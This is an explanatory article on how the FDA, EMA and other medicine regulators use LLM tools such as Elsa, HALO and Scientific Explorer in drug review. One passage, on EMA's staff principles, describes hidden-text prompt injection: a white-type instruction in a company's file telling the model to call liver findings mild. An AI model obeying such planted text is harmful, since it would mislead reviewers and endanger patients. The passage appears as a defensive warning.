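# AI systems inside drug regulators and health agencies

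## How a medicine is reviewed and where AI can enter

A drug regulator is a public agency that decides which medicines companies may test on people and which they may sell. In the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of the work is reading and writing. A company submits its evidence, and agency scientists check it and write up their conclusions. Since 2025, the FDA and several other regulators and health agencies have given their staff generative artificial intelligence (AI) tools for reading, summarising and drafting. The best-documented of these tools is Elsa, which the FDA launched on 2 June 2025.

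Such tools run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text in answer to a prompt. It builds the answer piece by piece, each time computing which fragment of a word is likely to come next. Developers train it further to give answers that users would find helpful. This process makes an LLM good at condensing a long report or turning notes into a letter, but it doesn't guarantee that what the LLM writes is true.

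How much that matters depends on the stage of review. One example is an imaginary tablet for type 2 diabetes with an active ingredient that the FDA has never approved (a "new molecular entity" in the agency's terms).

### Permission to test

A drug's sponsor, the company or institution developing it, starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND) describing the trials it wants to run. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", so the sponsor doesn't need explicit approval to begin the trials.

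Reviewers, the staff who assess parts of a submission, have that month to look for reasons to stop the trial. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, too little information to judge the risk, and a misleading investigator's brochure (the handbook for the doctors who run the trial). Later trials can also be put on hold if their design clearly cannot meet their own objectives. The director of the review division responsible for the application, or someone acting for the director, typically orders the hold. An LLM could compare the brochure with the animal study reports behind it, or check the proposed starting dose against the doses tested in animals. It could also draft the written explanation that the agency must send the sponsor within 30 days of a hold.

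The tablet then goes through three phases of trials. According to the FDA's outline for consumers, phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 up to about 300, and phase 3 several hundred to about 3,000. The sponsor runs these trials, which usually take years. The agency advises on their design, reads amended protocols and safety reports, and can still impose a hold, again usually in the division director's name. Here an LLM could mark what changed between two versions of a protocol, or find how the division answered a similar question from another sponsor, but no tool inside the agency can speed up enrolment or shorten a trial's planned length.

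### The application and the people who read it

If the trials succeed, the sponsor submits a new drug application, or a biologics license application for a biological product such as an antibody. According to FDA slides, a new drug application contains a module of summaries, followed by modules on manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal work, and clinical studies. It often runs to many thousands of pages.

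The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The regulations in the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* list the reasons it may refuse, some as simple as a missing form or the lack of an accurate English translation. Because this is checklist work, an LLM could make the first pass, and the division director normally signs a refusal. If an application passes the check but has a visible weakness, the team tells the sponsor in a letter by day 74, so that the sponsor doesn't first learn of it at the end of the review.

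After filing, each member of the team reviews his or her own section of the application in full, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, a page for patients. For instance, the medical officer and the statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. A supervisor in each discipline then reviews the result. Since the disciplines work in parallel, finishing one section early does little to speed up the whole review if another is unfinished.

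*Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page from a handbook of the FDA's drug centre, describes much of the primary review as an attempt to confirm the sponsor's conclusion that the drug is safe and effective. A medical reviewer may reanalyse the results in a group of patients that the sponsor never looked at separately, or disagree with the sponsor about which patients to include in the analysis. An LLM could find the relevant tables, compare them with the claims in the summaries, write code for a reanalysis and draft the descriptive parts of the review. The reviewer remains responsible for the written evaluation and its recommendation.

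### One request: summarise the liver findings

Suppose the medical reviewer of the diabetes tablet wants to know whether it harms the liver, and asks the tool to summarise all liver-related adverse events in the phase 3 trials. An adverse event is any medical problem that arises during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it.

An LLM that has not been given a drug application has no basis for answering questions about it, because the application is confidential and should not be in the model's training text. The model may still produce a summary that reads much like the liver section of a published review. It might state that no patient had severe liver injury and cite a table that does not exist. A fluent statement by a model that is false or cites something that does not exist is usually called a hallucination.

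Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem. The system first searches the application for passages that match the request and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages, ideally with page references that the reviewer can open. The model can still misstate a passage, and it can only use what the search has found. Suppose that three patients out of 1,800 showed signs of serious liver injury. The trial doctors recorded two of them as hepatitis and the third as "abdominal pain, left the study", and the blood values that pointed to liver injury in the third patient appeared only in a laboratory table. A search for liver terms could return the first two and miss the third. Every event in the summary would then be real, so checking the citations would not reveal the omission. When a safety question depends on a few patients, such an omission may do more damage than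 an invented reference, which a reviewer can detect by looking it up.

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools or data sources. Given the same request, it might search the laboratory data for every patient whose liver enzymes and bilirubin both rose above set limits, a combination that doctors treat as a warning of severe injury. It could then open those patients' case histories, compare its count with the sponsor's and draft a table. This gives it a better chance of finding the third patient. Using an agent also moves some choices from the reviewer to the software, such as which limits to apply and whether to count a patient with gallstones. An error in an early step carries through to the table, so the reviewer has to check the steps as well as the result to catch it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without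 checking it as one would another source, makes reviewers less likely to do this.

### Inspection, label and signature

While the reviewers work, inspectors visit trial sites and factories. At the trial sites, they compare the data that doctors reported to the sponsor with medical records and laboratory results, and look for fabricated or withheld data. At the factories, they check whether the manufacturer can make the drug to the required standard. An LLM could search past inspection reports, suggest which sites to visit and draft the new report, but a person still has to inspect the factory on site.

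The manufacturing review can hold up a drug even when its clinical results are good. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) describes manufacturing and facility problems as a leading cause of failed first attempts at approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business lobby and gives no count to support this claim, but the FDA also lists manufacturing among the reasons it delays or denies approval.

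For some drugs the agency also holds a public meeting of an advisory committee, a group of outside experts whose advice it usually follows but does not have to. An LLM could draft the background papers for the meeting. Towards the end of the review, the FDA and the sponsor negotiate the label, which is the prescribing information for doctors. An LLM could compare the proposed wording with the trial results and with the labels of similar drugs. The wording matters because a prominent warning about liver injury will affect prescribing more than an entry in a long list of side effects.

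A project manager then assembles the reviews and inspection reports into an "action package", the team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. The FDA's delegation of authority allows division directors to approve an application if the active ingredient is not new. New molecular entities ordinarily go one level higher, to the director of an office. In both cases, the official relies heavily on evaluations that other people have written and team leaders have already considered. An LLM could condense the package further for that official.

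The official's two main options are an approval letter and a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its present form and lists the deficiencies. When possible, the letter also recommends how the sponsor might address them. The sponsor can correct the deficiencies and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for an opportunity for a hearing. Complete response letters are common. In the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the preliminary first-cycle approval rates for applications filed the year before were 76 percent for priority applications and 68 percent for standard ones.

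The FDA keeps monitoring a medicine after approval, because trials of a few thousand people can miss rare harms. It collects reports of adverse events from ordinary use and can require the company to run further studies. Division directors have authority over regulatory actions on many drugs already on the market. An LLM could sort incoming reports, spot duplicates and pull out the details that suggest a link to the drug.

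### What a goal date promises

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies pay fees that supplement the FDA's public funding, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. Before the act, a review took more than 29 months on average, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The fees pay for staff and timely reviews but do not guarantee approval, as the consultant Steven Grossman noted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the current term ends on 30 September 2027.

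The deadlines depend on the kind of application. Priority review is for drugs that would be a significant improvement in treating a serious condition; the rest get standard review. The current terms are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the agency's letter of commitments:

| Submission | Standard review | Priority review | Clock starts |
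|---|---|---|---|
| New molecular entity or new biologic | 10 months | 6 months | After the 60-day filing period |
| Other new drug application | 10 months | 6 months | On receipt |
| Resubmission with minor items only (class 1) | 2 months | 2 months | On receipt |
| Any other resubmission (class 2) | 6 months | 6 months | On receipt |

For the diabetes tablet, the review period is about twelve months from submission under standard review and about eight under priority review. The last day of that period is the goal date. In *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025), Claud and Butler, two lawyers writing for drugmakers, call these timelines "sacred" to research teams and Wall Street.

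The FDA promises only to "review and act on" 90 percent of submissions on time, and acting means issuing a letter after a complete review. A complete response letter on the goal date meets the target just as an approval does, and the drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses the date. The agency may extend the date by three months, once per review cycle, if the sponsor submits a major amendment, such as a new safety study. The terms proposed for 2028 to 2032 would add another one-time extension, tied to the sponsor's response to problems found at an inspection, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

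The agency can act before the goal date. For priority drugs that meet an important public health need, the commitment letter provides for an expedited review, in which the team plans to act at least a month early. If the team finds significant deficiencies, the review returns to the ordinary priority timetable.

In the European Union, a scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses applications for most new kinds of medicine, with assessors from two member states in the lead, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision. The long-standing timetable gives the committee up to 210 days of active assessment, or 150 under an accelerated procedure. Those days exclude "clock stops", which often last several months while the company prepares answers to the committee's questions. In the United States the clock generally keeps running while the sponsor answers,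 so European day counts and American goal dates are not directly comparable. An LLM could merge the comments of national experts into one list of questions, or check the company's answers against that list.

Putting an LLM inside the agency raises two questions. The first is whether it relieves the bottleneck, the stage whose capacity or duration limits the whole process. Saving an hour on drafting does not speed up the review if the file then waits for a factory inspection or new data from the sponsor. The second is whether the LLM can change the decision, as it might if the third liver patient's case never reached the official who signs.

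## What the FDA says it has deployed

The FDA has described its AI tools in press releases, privacy assessments, conference talks and a yearly inventory of government AI. These sources are fairly good evidence of what the agency deployed and when, but much weaker evidence of how much the tools help, because officials quoted a few striking figures and published almost none of the data behind them.

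### The rollout in 2025

The programme began with a pilot among scientific reviewers. On 8 May 2025 (the date given in McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA teases faster approval times with new agency-wide AI tool*), Commissioner Martin Makary announced that the pilot was complete and told every center, as the FDA's main divisions are called, to start deploying generative AI immediately. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most medicines, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines and gene therapies, among other products. The FDA promised that all centers would be using one secure system "integrated with FDA's internal data platforms" by 30 June. Jeremy Walsh, the newly appointed chief AI officer, and Sridhar Mantha, who had recently led CDER's Office of Business Informatics, coordinated the work.

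The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June, four weeks before the deadline. It presented Elsa as an assistant for reading, writing and summarising, open to all staff from scientific reviewers to the investigators who inspect factories. Elsa seems to have developed from an earlier tool called CDER-GPT, according to Chew and Yang (2026) in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*. Chew and Yang, attorneys who write for companies that run clinical trials, also say the consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa, but they cite no source for that.

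On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all employees tools to build AI agents. The agents could use various AI models, and the agency listed human oversight among their "built-in guidelines". Using them was optional. To encourage staff to try, the agency ran a two-month contest in which they built agents and showed them at an internal science event in January 2026.

### How Elsa found documents in 2025

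The FDA's *PTA / PIA* (2025), a privacy assessment of Elsa from September of that year, is the most detailed official description of the early version and describes two ways to use it. In general chat, the LLM answered from its training and any document the user attached. In "document library" mode, Elsa first searched files the user had assembled, then combined what it found with the model's general knowledge.

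Take again the medical reviewer who wants to know whether the diabetes tablet harms the liver. Chew and Yang list the parts of Elsa's search system as document stores, embedding models, vector databases and prompt templates. In a system with those parts, the question normally travels like this:

1. The reviewer uploads the study reports to a library. Software extracts the text and cuts it into passages.
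2. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores the lists.
3. The reviewer types the question. The embedding model converts it in the same way, and the database returns the passages whose numbers lie closest to it.
4. The software inserts those passages into a prepared prompt, and the LLM writes its answer from them.

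According to the privacy assessment, Elsa gave no access to internal FDA databases and drew no data from other FDA systems, so reviewers still had to find the files themselves. The integration that the agency had promised for 30 June 2025 had therefore not happened by late September. In NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, a reviewer attributed the lack of integration to worries about patient privacy and said that the FDA did not want engineers at Anthropic, whose model Elsa used, to see its files. According to the assessment, no third party had access to the system.

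Manual uploading limited the time Elsa could save because someone had to collect the documents first, but it also let the reviewer know which documents an answer could draw on. Users could not see one another's prompts or answers, and each library's owner chose who else could open it.

### Why Elsa changed models

The September 2025 assessment lists three models: Claude Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, and Titan Embeddings, an Amazon model that converts text into numbers. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* cites a report by the news site STAT that the FDA originally built Elsa on Claude. According to Chew and Yang, the system ran in GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work.

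Claude was dropped because Anthropic and the Department of Defense disagreed over how the military could use the company's systems, a dispute unrelated to medicines. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that the department wanted unfettered use, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it had six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop, and the defence secretary moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic contested the designation.

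On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, cut off its employees' direct access to Claude, but an FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude still worked in Elsa just after HHS emailed staff about the cutoff. According to a banner on an internal FDA website, Gemini, which was already available in Elsa, "will become the primary model going forward". The employee considered Claude much better than Gemini at analysing study reports.

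Google's products had already been part of the system for some months. The FDA's *PTA / PIA* (2025) for Google Cloud Platform, signed in December 2025, describes Google tools that developers would use to maintain Elsa's models and add resources to Elsa. A companion form, the FDA's *PTA / PIA* (2025) for Google Workspace, lists Gemini, the NotebookLM research assistant and ready-made agents among the products supporting Elsa. Only developers and administrators could open these Google systems directly. Any use by other staff went through Elsa.

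Even so, Chew and Yang argue that replacing the main model would be a large job, because the FDA had tuned Elsa's prompts and search system to Claude and would have to rebuild and retest every step from document search to summary. They also warn that Elsa might have to leave Amazon's cloud if Gemini could not run there. Their account of the tuning rests on press reports, but their warning about the cloud proved correct. By May 2026 the FDA described Elsa as built within Google Cloud, in an environment authorised at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services.

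That announcement does not name an LLM, so the public evidence that Gemini became the primary model comes mainly from the March banner. The announcement also does not compare Elsa's answers before and after the move. That comparison matters because much of the evidence about Elsa consists of tests and complaints from 2025, when the tool had a different main model, ran in a different cloud, and had no link to the agency's databases.

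### HALO and Elsa 4.0

The FDA linked Elsa to its databases on 6 May 2026, when it launched Elsa 4.0 and a platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO merged more than 40 data sources, systems and portals that the centers had used for applications and submissions. Staff could now start to query this data without uploading documents to each chat.

His description was slightly premature. The agency had finished merging the sources but had only begun integrating HALO with Elsa, and Walsh himself said that Elsa would "soon" become the main way into the FDA's systems. The integration began ten months after its original deadline.

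Elsa 4.0 also added custom agents, document generation, data analysis with charts, dictation and better search in large collections. It can convert scanned pages into searchable text, which may matter as much to reviewers as the other features, because a text search cannot find words stored only as an image. The release also lists web search, but states that Elsa "is not connected to the internet". It mentions "refreshed secure web data", which suggests that Elsa searches a stored copy of web pages that the agency updates from time to time.

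Mantha, by then acting chief information officer, told the 2026 annual conference of the Food and Drug Law Institute that the agency combines retrieval-augmented generation with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to a client summary by the law firm Skadden. MCP is an open standard, first published by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting an LLM to other software. For each data source, a small program called a server gives the model a list of the requests it accepts, such as "return the laboratory results for this study". The LLM writes a request, the server carries it out, and the software adds the result to the prompt.

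This kind of request can fetch exact rows from a database, whereas a search by meaning returns passages that resemble the question. It could find the third patient with liver problems on the diabetes tablet, whose warning signs appeared only in a laboratory table, if HALO makes the laboratory data available as database rows and the model sends the right request.

Mantha stressed that, because each request passes through a server, the agency can record which data the model received. Such a record would help an auditor find where a statement came from, but it would not show whether the model had read the data correctly. He also said that the agency does not fine-tune models (train them further) on companies' proprietary data.

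HALO also leaves more of the choice of evidence to software. When reviewers assembled a library by hand, they had at least seen the list of files. With HALO, they may not notice when a search across dozens of merged sources misses an important report. But the search can also find relevant material they did not know existed, such as advice the agency gave the same sponsor years earlier.

Merging the centers' data meant the FDA had to control who can see what. Skadden mentions "tenant-and-persona tools" that govern access across centers such as CDER and CBER. In ordinary software usage, a tenant is a group of users whose data is kept apart from other groups' data on the same platform, and a persona is a role with its own permissions. If the FDA uses the terms this way, a medical reviewer in CDER could query different records from an inspector or a reviewer in CBER. The officials did not list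 the roles or rules. Separating data by center also does not keep rival sponsors' files apart within CDER, which is a different legal problem. HALO does not include data from outside the agency, such as electronic health records.

### New leaders and a new word

Most of the people who had driven the programme left soon afterwards. Makary resigned, and Kyle Diamantas took over as acting commissioner in May 2026, the month Elsa 4.0 launched. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that Walsh and Mantha had left by late July. Diamantas said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led or governed the agency-wide work.

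Diamantas also had a short tenure. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that he was leaving the agency and that Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who had been acting commissioner before, would replace him. The White House had withdrawn Heidi Overton's nomination for the permanent post the previous month. Brenner is the third person to lead the FDA since Elsa 4.0 launched.

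On 29 September 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The FDA (2026) began doing so in new public documents on 16 November. Older guidance and regulations will keep the old term until their next substantive revision, and the agency still uses it when quoting statutes that contain it. The trade body RAPS reported the change to companies that deal with the agency in *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*, but the change creates no new requirements for them.

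The new term can mislead because "superintelligence", in writing about AI, usually means a system that far exceeds human abilities. The order defines SI as exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so an "SI tool" on an FDA page is the same kind of tool as an "AI tool" on an older one. The FDA's main page on the subject, also dated 16 November, introduces SI as technology "formerly known as artificial intelligence" and describes the agency's tools as helping employees.

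### What staff are meant to use it for

Since June 2025 the agency has named a long list of uses, some of them already running and others only intended.

| Area | Use | Where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Speeding up the review of trial protocols; comparing labels; writing code for databases of nonclinical (laboratory and animal) data | FDA, June 2025 |
| Review | Agents for pre-market review and "review validation" | FDA, December 2025 |
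| Review | Gathering guidance, regulatory history and literature; judging toxicity from published studies | Skadden, 2026 conference |
| Safety monitoring | Summarising adverse events to support a product's safety profile | FDA, June 2025 |
| Safety monitoring | Agents for surveillance after approval | FDA, December 2025 |
| Inspection and compliance | Picking out high-priority inspection targets | FDA, June 2025 |
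| Inspection and compliance | Finding low-risk sites for one-day inspections; analysing data before and after visits; work on warning letters about advertising | Skadden, 2026 conference |
| Office work | Sorting public comments; redacting documents for release, with a claimed accuracy of 98 percent | Skadden, 2026 conference |

Many of these uses prepare material for a person to read, but choosing inspection sites comes closer to a decision. In a pilot that the agency announced on the same day as Elsa 4.0, AI identifies facilities that look low-risk enough for a one-day screening visit. If the software wrongly puts a factory in that group, inspectors have less time to find problems there, and the mistake may go unnoticed until something fails. The tool launched in 2025 was already pointing inspectors to high-priority targets. Mistakes of that kind are easier to notice because a full inspection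 of a clean factory finds little.

Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, told the conference that an inspection run entirely by AI remains theoretical. Most of his examples came from food. One pilot uses AI to search shrimp data for patterns that suggest adulteration or fraud. Another use helps staff judge from published papers whether a substance is toxic. Musser said an AI tool may report that a hundred papers call a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing which studies were well designed. Its answers can also change from one query to the next. Study quality matters in drug review too, since one large, well-run trial can outweigh many small ones.

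The FDA maintains that people stay in charge. The September 2025 assessment of Elsa says that the tool does not determine final outcomes. The May 2026 release goes further and claims that human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but it does not explain how a reviewer would verify every input to a search across more than 40 merged sources. Skadden also mentions REN Bench, an automated framework for checking LLM outputs against the FDA's datasets.

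### Three days, 70 percent and 148 percent

The best-known claim about time saved comes from Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in CDER's Office of New Drugs, who said in the May 2025 announcement that the technology had made it possible to "perform scientific review tasks in minutes that used to take three days". In the same release, Makary spoke more generally of tasks that went from days to minutes. McDermott Will & Emery then told clients that AI "allows" tasks that typically take days to be done in minutes, without mentioning that the figure was one official's recollection.

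The release does not identify the tasks or the tool, or say how many reviewers took part, how often they found errors, or whether the minutes include checking the output. Liu's remark may well be accurate for certain jobs, such as pulling comparable passages out of hundreds of pages, but an estimate for a whole review would require knowing how often those jobs arise.

At the 2026 conference, officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, regulatory history and submissions, and that AI was cutting this "dramatically", in Skadden's paraphrase. If the estimate is right, HALO is aimed at a large share of the work. Skadden's summary includes no survey or time log to support the estimate, and no figure for the reduction.

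The main figure for uptake is from December 2025, when the FDA said that more than 70 percent of staff had voluntarily used Elsa, "according to internal agency data". The release does not say over what period or how often, so someone who tried the tool once could count the same as someone who drafted every memo with it. The agency could have published a finer breakdown, since Elsa keeps users' prompts and, according to the privacy assessment, the FDA analyses aggregate data on use. The figure is decent evidence that most employees had at least tried the tool, but it doesn't show how many reviewers relied on it for an application. Like Liu's remark, it predates HALO and the change of model.

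An executive order requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and HHS publishes a yearly inventory that includes the FDA. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, compared the inventories for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The number of uses listed by the FDA rose by 148 percent, the largest increase among the four health agencies in the comparison, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. The think tank cautioned that some increases may "reflect new reporting requirements rather than new deployments".

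Fierce Biotech gives no totals, but its article lists the FDA's uses by stage as 13 in pre-deployment, 12 in pilots, 42 deployed and none retired, which add up to 67. The article labels these numbers as percentages, but they are almost certainly counts. Its figures for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) add up to 124, too high for percentages, and Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) gives 124 as the total number of NIH uses in 2025. On that reading, the FDA listed 67 uses in 2025, about 63 percent of them already deployed, and a rise of 148 percent implies 27 uses the year before.

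Growth from such a small base looks dramatic, and other agencies were adding entries too. The HHS total rose 65 percent, according to Federal News Network. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that listed uses across the federal government rose 105 percent, from 1,757 to 3,611.

The entries also differ greatly in size. One FDA entry in the 2024 HHS inventory covers automation tools and a data warehouse for "BE assessments", presumably bioequivalence, the test of whether a generic drug performs like the original. A simple count of uses gives such a project the same weight as Elsa, even though it may serve a single office and Elsa is open to the whole agency.

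## What other regulators and health agencies have deployed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began with a narrower tool than Elsa. On 4 March 2024 it launched Scientific Explorer, a search engine for European regulators' existing advice and assessments. According to EMA's FAQ, *Scientific Explorer* (2026), AI generates no text that assessors will consider in a procedure. Sweden's regulator has since gone further with a tool that answers questions. In the United States, Medicare is testing AI much closer to a decision, in judging which treatments it will pay for.

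### EMA's search through past decisions

EMA first built Scientific Explorer for scientific advice, the procedure in which a company asks regulators whether its planned studies would answer their questions. The sponsor of the diabetes tablet might ask whether a one-year trial is long enough to judge the risk to the liver. EMA replies in a letter, and the assessors working on it want to know what the agency told other sponsors in similar cases.

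An LLM prepares the old letters for searching by using a fixed set of prompts, written by EMA, to extract regulatory and scientific information from each letter and sort it into categories. Assessors then search these extracts, the full text and the records of each procedure, and read the passage in the original letter. The model is a version of OpenAI's technology reserved for EMA. It runs on servers in the EU, and EMA does not use its data to train new models.

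Because users can't change the extraction prompts, EMA could check the model's extracts before anyone relied on them. Staff from EMA and national agencies extracted the same information by hand from a set of documents and scored the model against their own work. They used two measures. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of the items in the documents that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

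F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, which EMA takes as a sign of "a high degree of precision and reliability". That is a respectable result for extraction, but the same F1 score can result from quite different kinds of error. A score of 0.89 could come from precision and recall of 0.89 each, or from precision of 0.98 and recall of about 0.81. In the second case, the extracts would almost never be wrong but would leave out nearly a fifth of what they should contain. EMA doesn't publish precision, recall or the number of documents. It also reworded prompts to raise the score, so if it used the same documents for the rewording and the final test, the published range is probably slightly too high.

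In March 2026 EMA extended the search to public assessment reports on first applications to market a medicine for human use, according to EMA's *Artificial intelligence*. The tool could then be used in the main assessment as well as at the advice stage. Someone assessing the tablet could look up how the committee had treated raised liver enzymes in earlier diabetes drugs.

The precedents a search returns can influence a decision even when the software writes nothing. If the search finds a case in which the committee accepted a one-year trial but misses two in which it asked for a longer one, the assessor may advise the sponsor that one year is acceptable. EMA trains users before they start and strongly advises them to check the source documents. These measures protect against incorrect extracts but not against letters the search missed. EMA says the tool makes searching more efficient but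 doesn't say how many hours it saves.

### Sweden's toolbox for assessors

National agencies supply most of the assessors in the European system, and some build their own software. Becaris Publishing, a medical research publisher, summarized EMA's first yearly review of AI and reported 27 AI tools in use across the network in 2024, 14 of them from national agencies. Many of EMA's own tools did office work, such as processing invoices or redacting commercial information, and a pilot called ChatGPT@EMA was under way.

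The Swedish Medical Products Agency shares its tools with the rest of the network. Since 2024 its AI@MPA toolbox, a set of web applications, has helped assessors to search product information and find relevant guidelines and earlier assessment reports. According to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), the agency made three additions in 2025:

- REGULUS, short for "Regulatory universal support", is a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions.
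- PACKSIM searches for medicine packages that resemble one another, presumably so that assessors can spot packs that people might confuse.
- SCHEMA places chemical structures on a map so that assessors can apply safety data from known substances to a new small molecule.

In a safety assessment of the diabetes tablet, SCHEMA might point the assessor to a chemically similar drug that damaged the liver, and prompt a question to the sponsor that nobody would otherwise have asked. It might also reassure the assessor too easily, since a small change in a molecule can change how the body breaks it down. The result is best treated as a reason to look at particular data.

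REGULUS is more like Elsa. In October 2025, the programme for the Swedish Academy of Pharmaceutical Sciences' *Nordic Regulatory Affairs Meeting* described it as a newly launched internal system to support the agency's assessors. EMA's *AI@MPA toolbox* slides list 24 agencies that use the toolbox as a whole, including those of France, Germany and Italy. An agency may be listed even if only one of its assessors has used the toolbox. The Observatory report has no accuracy figures for REGULUS.

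According to the same slides, the toolbox protects confidential files by giving each user a temporary, separate workspace and deleting uploaded documents immediately. Assessors can therefore use parts of a company's application as search material. Elsa, by contrast, keeps users' prompts. The Swedish arrangement lowers the risk of a leak, but it may make it harder to determine months later which pages the software had access to when it gave an answer.

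### European rules for staff

EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) has given staff across the network common advice on LLMs since August 2024. EMA asks users to find out who controls the system they are using, to keep personal data and trade secrets out of prompts, and to review every output, with more checking where an error could do more harm. It also warns staff that a model's training data may not include the information needed to answer a question about a new active substance, the kind of product that takes the most assessment.

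The principles warn about hidden text, which a human reader doesn't see but which can change an LLM's behaviour once someone pastes the document into a prompt. For instance, a file might contain an instruction in white type to describe the liver findings as mild. The principles tell staff to be careful when copying and, for raw data, to make sure they trust the source. This advice is harder for a regulator to follow than for most users, because much of its material comes from companies that want a favourable decision.

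Asking the model to quote exact sentences, one of the suggested checks, gives the assessor something to compare with the original. Another, asking it to confirm its own answer, is weaker because whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to confirm it. Under the principles, staff need only "consider" disclosing when a text is mostly the work of an LLM, so an assessor could follow them and still leave a machine-drafted passage unmarked.

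### What EMA plans next

EMA and the heads of the national agencies have scheduled two more search tools, SPC Reader and SPC Search, for the last quarter of 2026, according to the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's workplan to 2028, *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026). An SPC, or summary of product characteristics, is the European counterpart of the American label. EMA's slides, *SPC reader*, describe SPC Reader as a way to search information on veterinary medicines, so it will do little for the review of human drugs.

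AI assistants for finding information are due in the second quarter of 2027. The group plans to revise the LLM principles in the third quarter, so staff may use the assistants for some months under principles written before the assistants were introduced.

Workshops with national agencies in 2025 collected 61 possible uses of AI. The network is still choosing solutions for these needs, whereas many of the FDA's entries in the US inventory are already deployed. EMA plans a shared collection of tested prompts for drafting, summarising and quality checks. Assessors in different countries could then use the same prompts, which should make their results easier to compare but would also spread any flaw in a prompt across the network.

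A less prominent item in the workplan may matter more for safety questions. EMA has been running a pilot in which its human medicines committee receives patient-level data from clinical studies, and it intends to make such submissions systematic between 2026 and 2028. An agent can look for the third liver patient in a laboratory table only if the agency has the table. Until the change is complete, even a very capable model at EMA would often have to work from the company's own reports.

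By November 2026, EMA's web page for its AI material, *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan*, listed data analysis to inform decisions about medicines among the uses for which European regulators were developing and introducing tools. There is still little evidence that assessors can rely on such tools. The Observatory report lists model validation and audit frameworks for regulatory assessment as research gaps. EMA researchers and their partners surveyed 273 people, including regulators, company staff and patients, and the accuracy and reliability of AI tools was the top research priority "by a substantial margin", according to Taylor (2026) in *Euro Roundup*.

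AI could also affect decisions through guidance. Pink Sheet's *EMA Explores Using AI Language Models To Refine Oncology Guidance* is about a possible use of AI on the guidance that tells companies how to test cancer medicines. A changed sentence in a guideline could alter the design of many trials, while an error in a summary affects one application. But a guideline also has far more readers before it takes effect.

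### Britain and the wider group of regulators

In 2020, before the current wave of chatbots, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) hired Genpact to supply AI software for the large number of adverse-event reports it expected from Covid-19 vaccines. The agency wanted to process the reports quickly without losing details that patients and doctors had described in their own words. Sorting is a bottleneck in this post-approval work because reports keep arriving even when staff don't have time to read them.

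In an April 2024 paper on AI and medical products, the MHRA described how machine learning could help with the first check of the documents in an application to market a medicine. This step resembles the FDA's filing check, and an error there would usually cause a delay, since a person still has to assess the drug. The paper is evidence of what the agency intended in 2024, but gives little indication of how much its assessors use AI now.

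Regulators elsewhere are trying tools for other stages. According to EMA, the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities, a forum where agencies from around the world compare methods, discussed two of them in 2025. One is a chatbot that serves as the first point of contact for clinical trial applications. The other supports a structured assessment of the quality section in applications for generic drugs. Generics are a sensible place to start because the applications resemble one another and assessors often ask the same questions. EMA did not name the agencies behind the tools or give results for either in its account.

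### A general chatbot for the US health department

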